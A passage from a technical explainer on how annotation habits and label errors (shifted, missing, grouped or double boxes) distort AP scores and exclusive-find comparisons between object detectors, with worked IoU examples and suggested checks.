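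Labels can also distort a score even when every box is correct. In the grape dataset, annotators mostly drew boxes around whole leaves for mosaic virus disease but around individual spots for the other five diseases. Mosaic virus disease had the fewest test objects but the highest AP in all five configurations. When Wang shrank its boxes to a quarter of their area and retrained the detector, its AP fell from 76.1% to 45.5%. Smaller boxes are harder to match, which may explain part of the fall.

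But the detector also raised 66% fewer false alarms for mosaic virus on pictures of cassava, maize and tomato plants, which cannot have a grape disease. Large boxes were not the only cause, because giving black rot similarly large boxes produced no false alarms for black rot on those pictures. A detector's lead on one class may therefore partly reflect how annotators drew that class's boxes.

### How a bad label creates a false exclusive find

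Suppose a car is 40 pixels wide and the annotator's box is the right size but 8 pixels too far to the right. Two detectors also produce boxes of the right size, but detector 1's is 6 pixels too far to the left and detector 2's is 6 pixels too far to the right. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.74 with the car itself, but measured against the label, detector 1 has an IoU of 0.48 and detector 2 has 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, only detector 2 is counted as finding the car, although both boxes are equally accurate.

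A missing label more often hides a real exclusive find than creates a false one. If only one detector finds an unlabelled car, its correct box counts as a false positive and the car appears in none of the four sets. A false exclusive find can arise when two people stand side by side and only the person on the left has a label. Suppose their boxes are 100 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 30 pixels. Detector 1 finds only the person on the right, and detector 2 finds neither. Detector 1's box has an IoU of 0.54 with the label on the left, so it is credited with an exclusive find of a person it missed.

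Group labels and double labels cause similar errors. If one label covers a bunch of bananas, a detector that draws a single box around the bunch is counted as finding it, while one that correctly outlines each banana is counted as missing it. If an armchair has two labels, one for a chair and one for a couch, a detector that outputs "chair" and one that outputs "couch" are each credited with an object the other missed, even though both found the same armchair.

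The analyst can catch many of these cases by computing the four sets on both COCO and COCO-ReM and checking which finds are exclusive in both. On datasets without corrected labels, the analyst can set aside borderline cases. With an average label error of 0.11, an exclusive find at a threshold of 0.5 is doubtful if the other detector's best box of the right class has an IoU above about 0.39. For small objects, the label error is closer to 0.2, so the cut-off should be about 0.3. The analyst can then estimate how many of the remaining exclusive finds are due to bad labels by inspecting a random sample without knowing which detector found each one.
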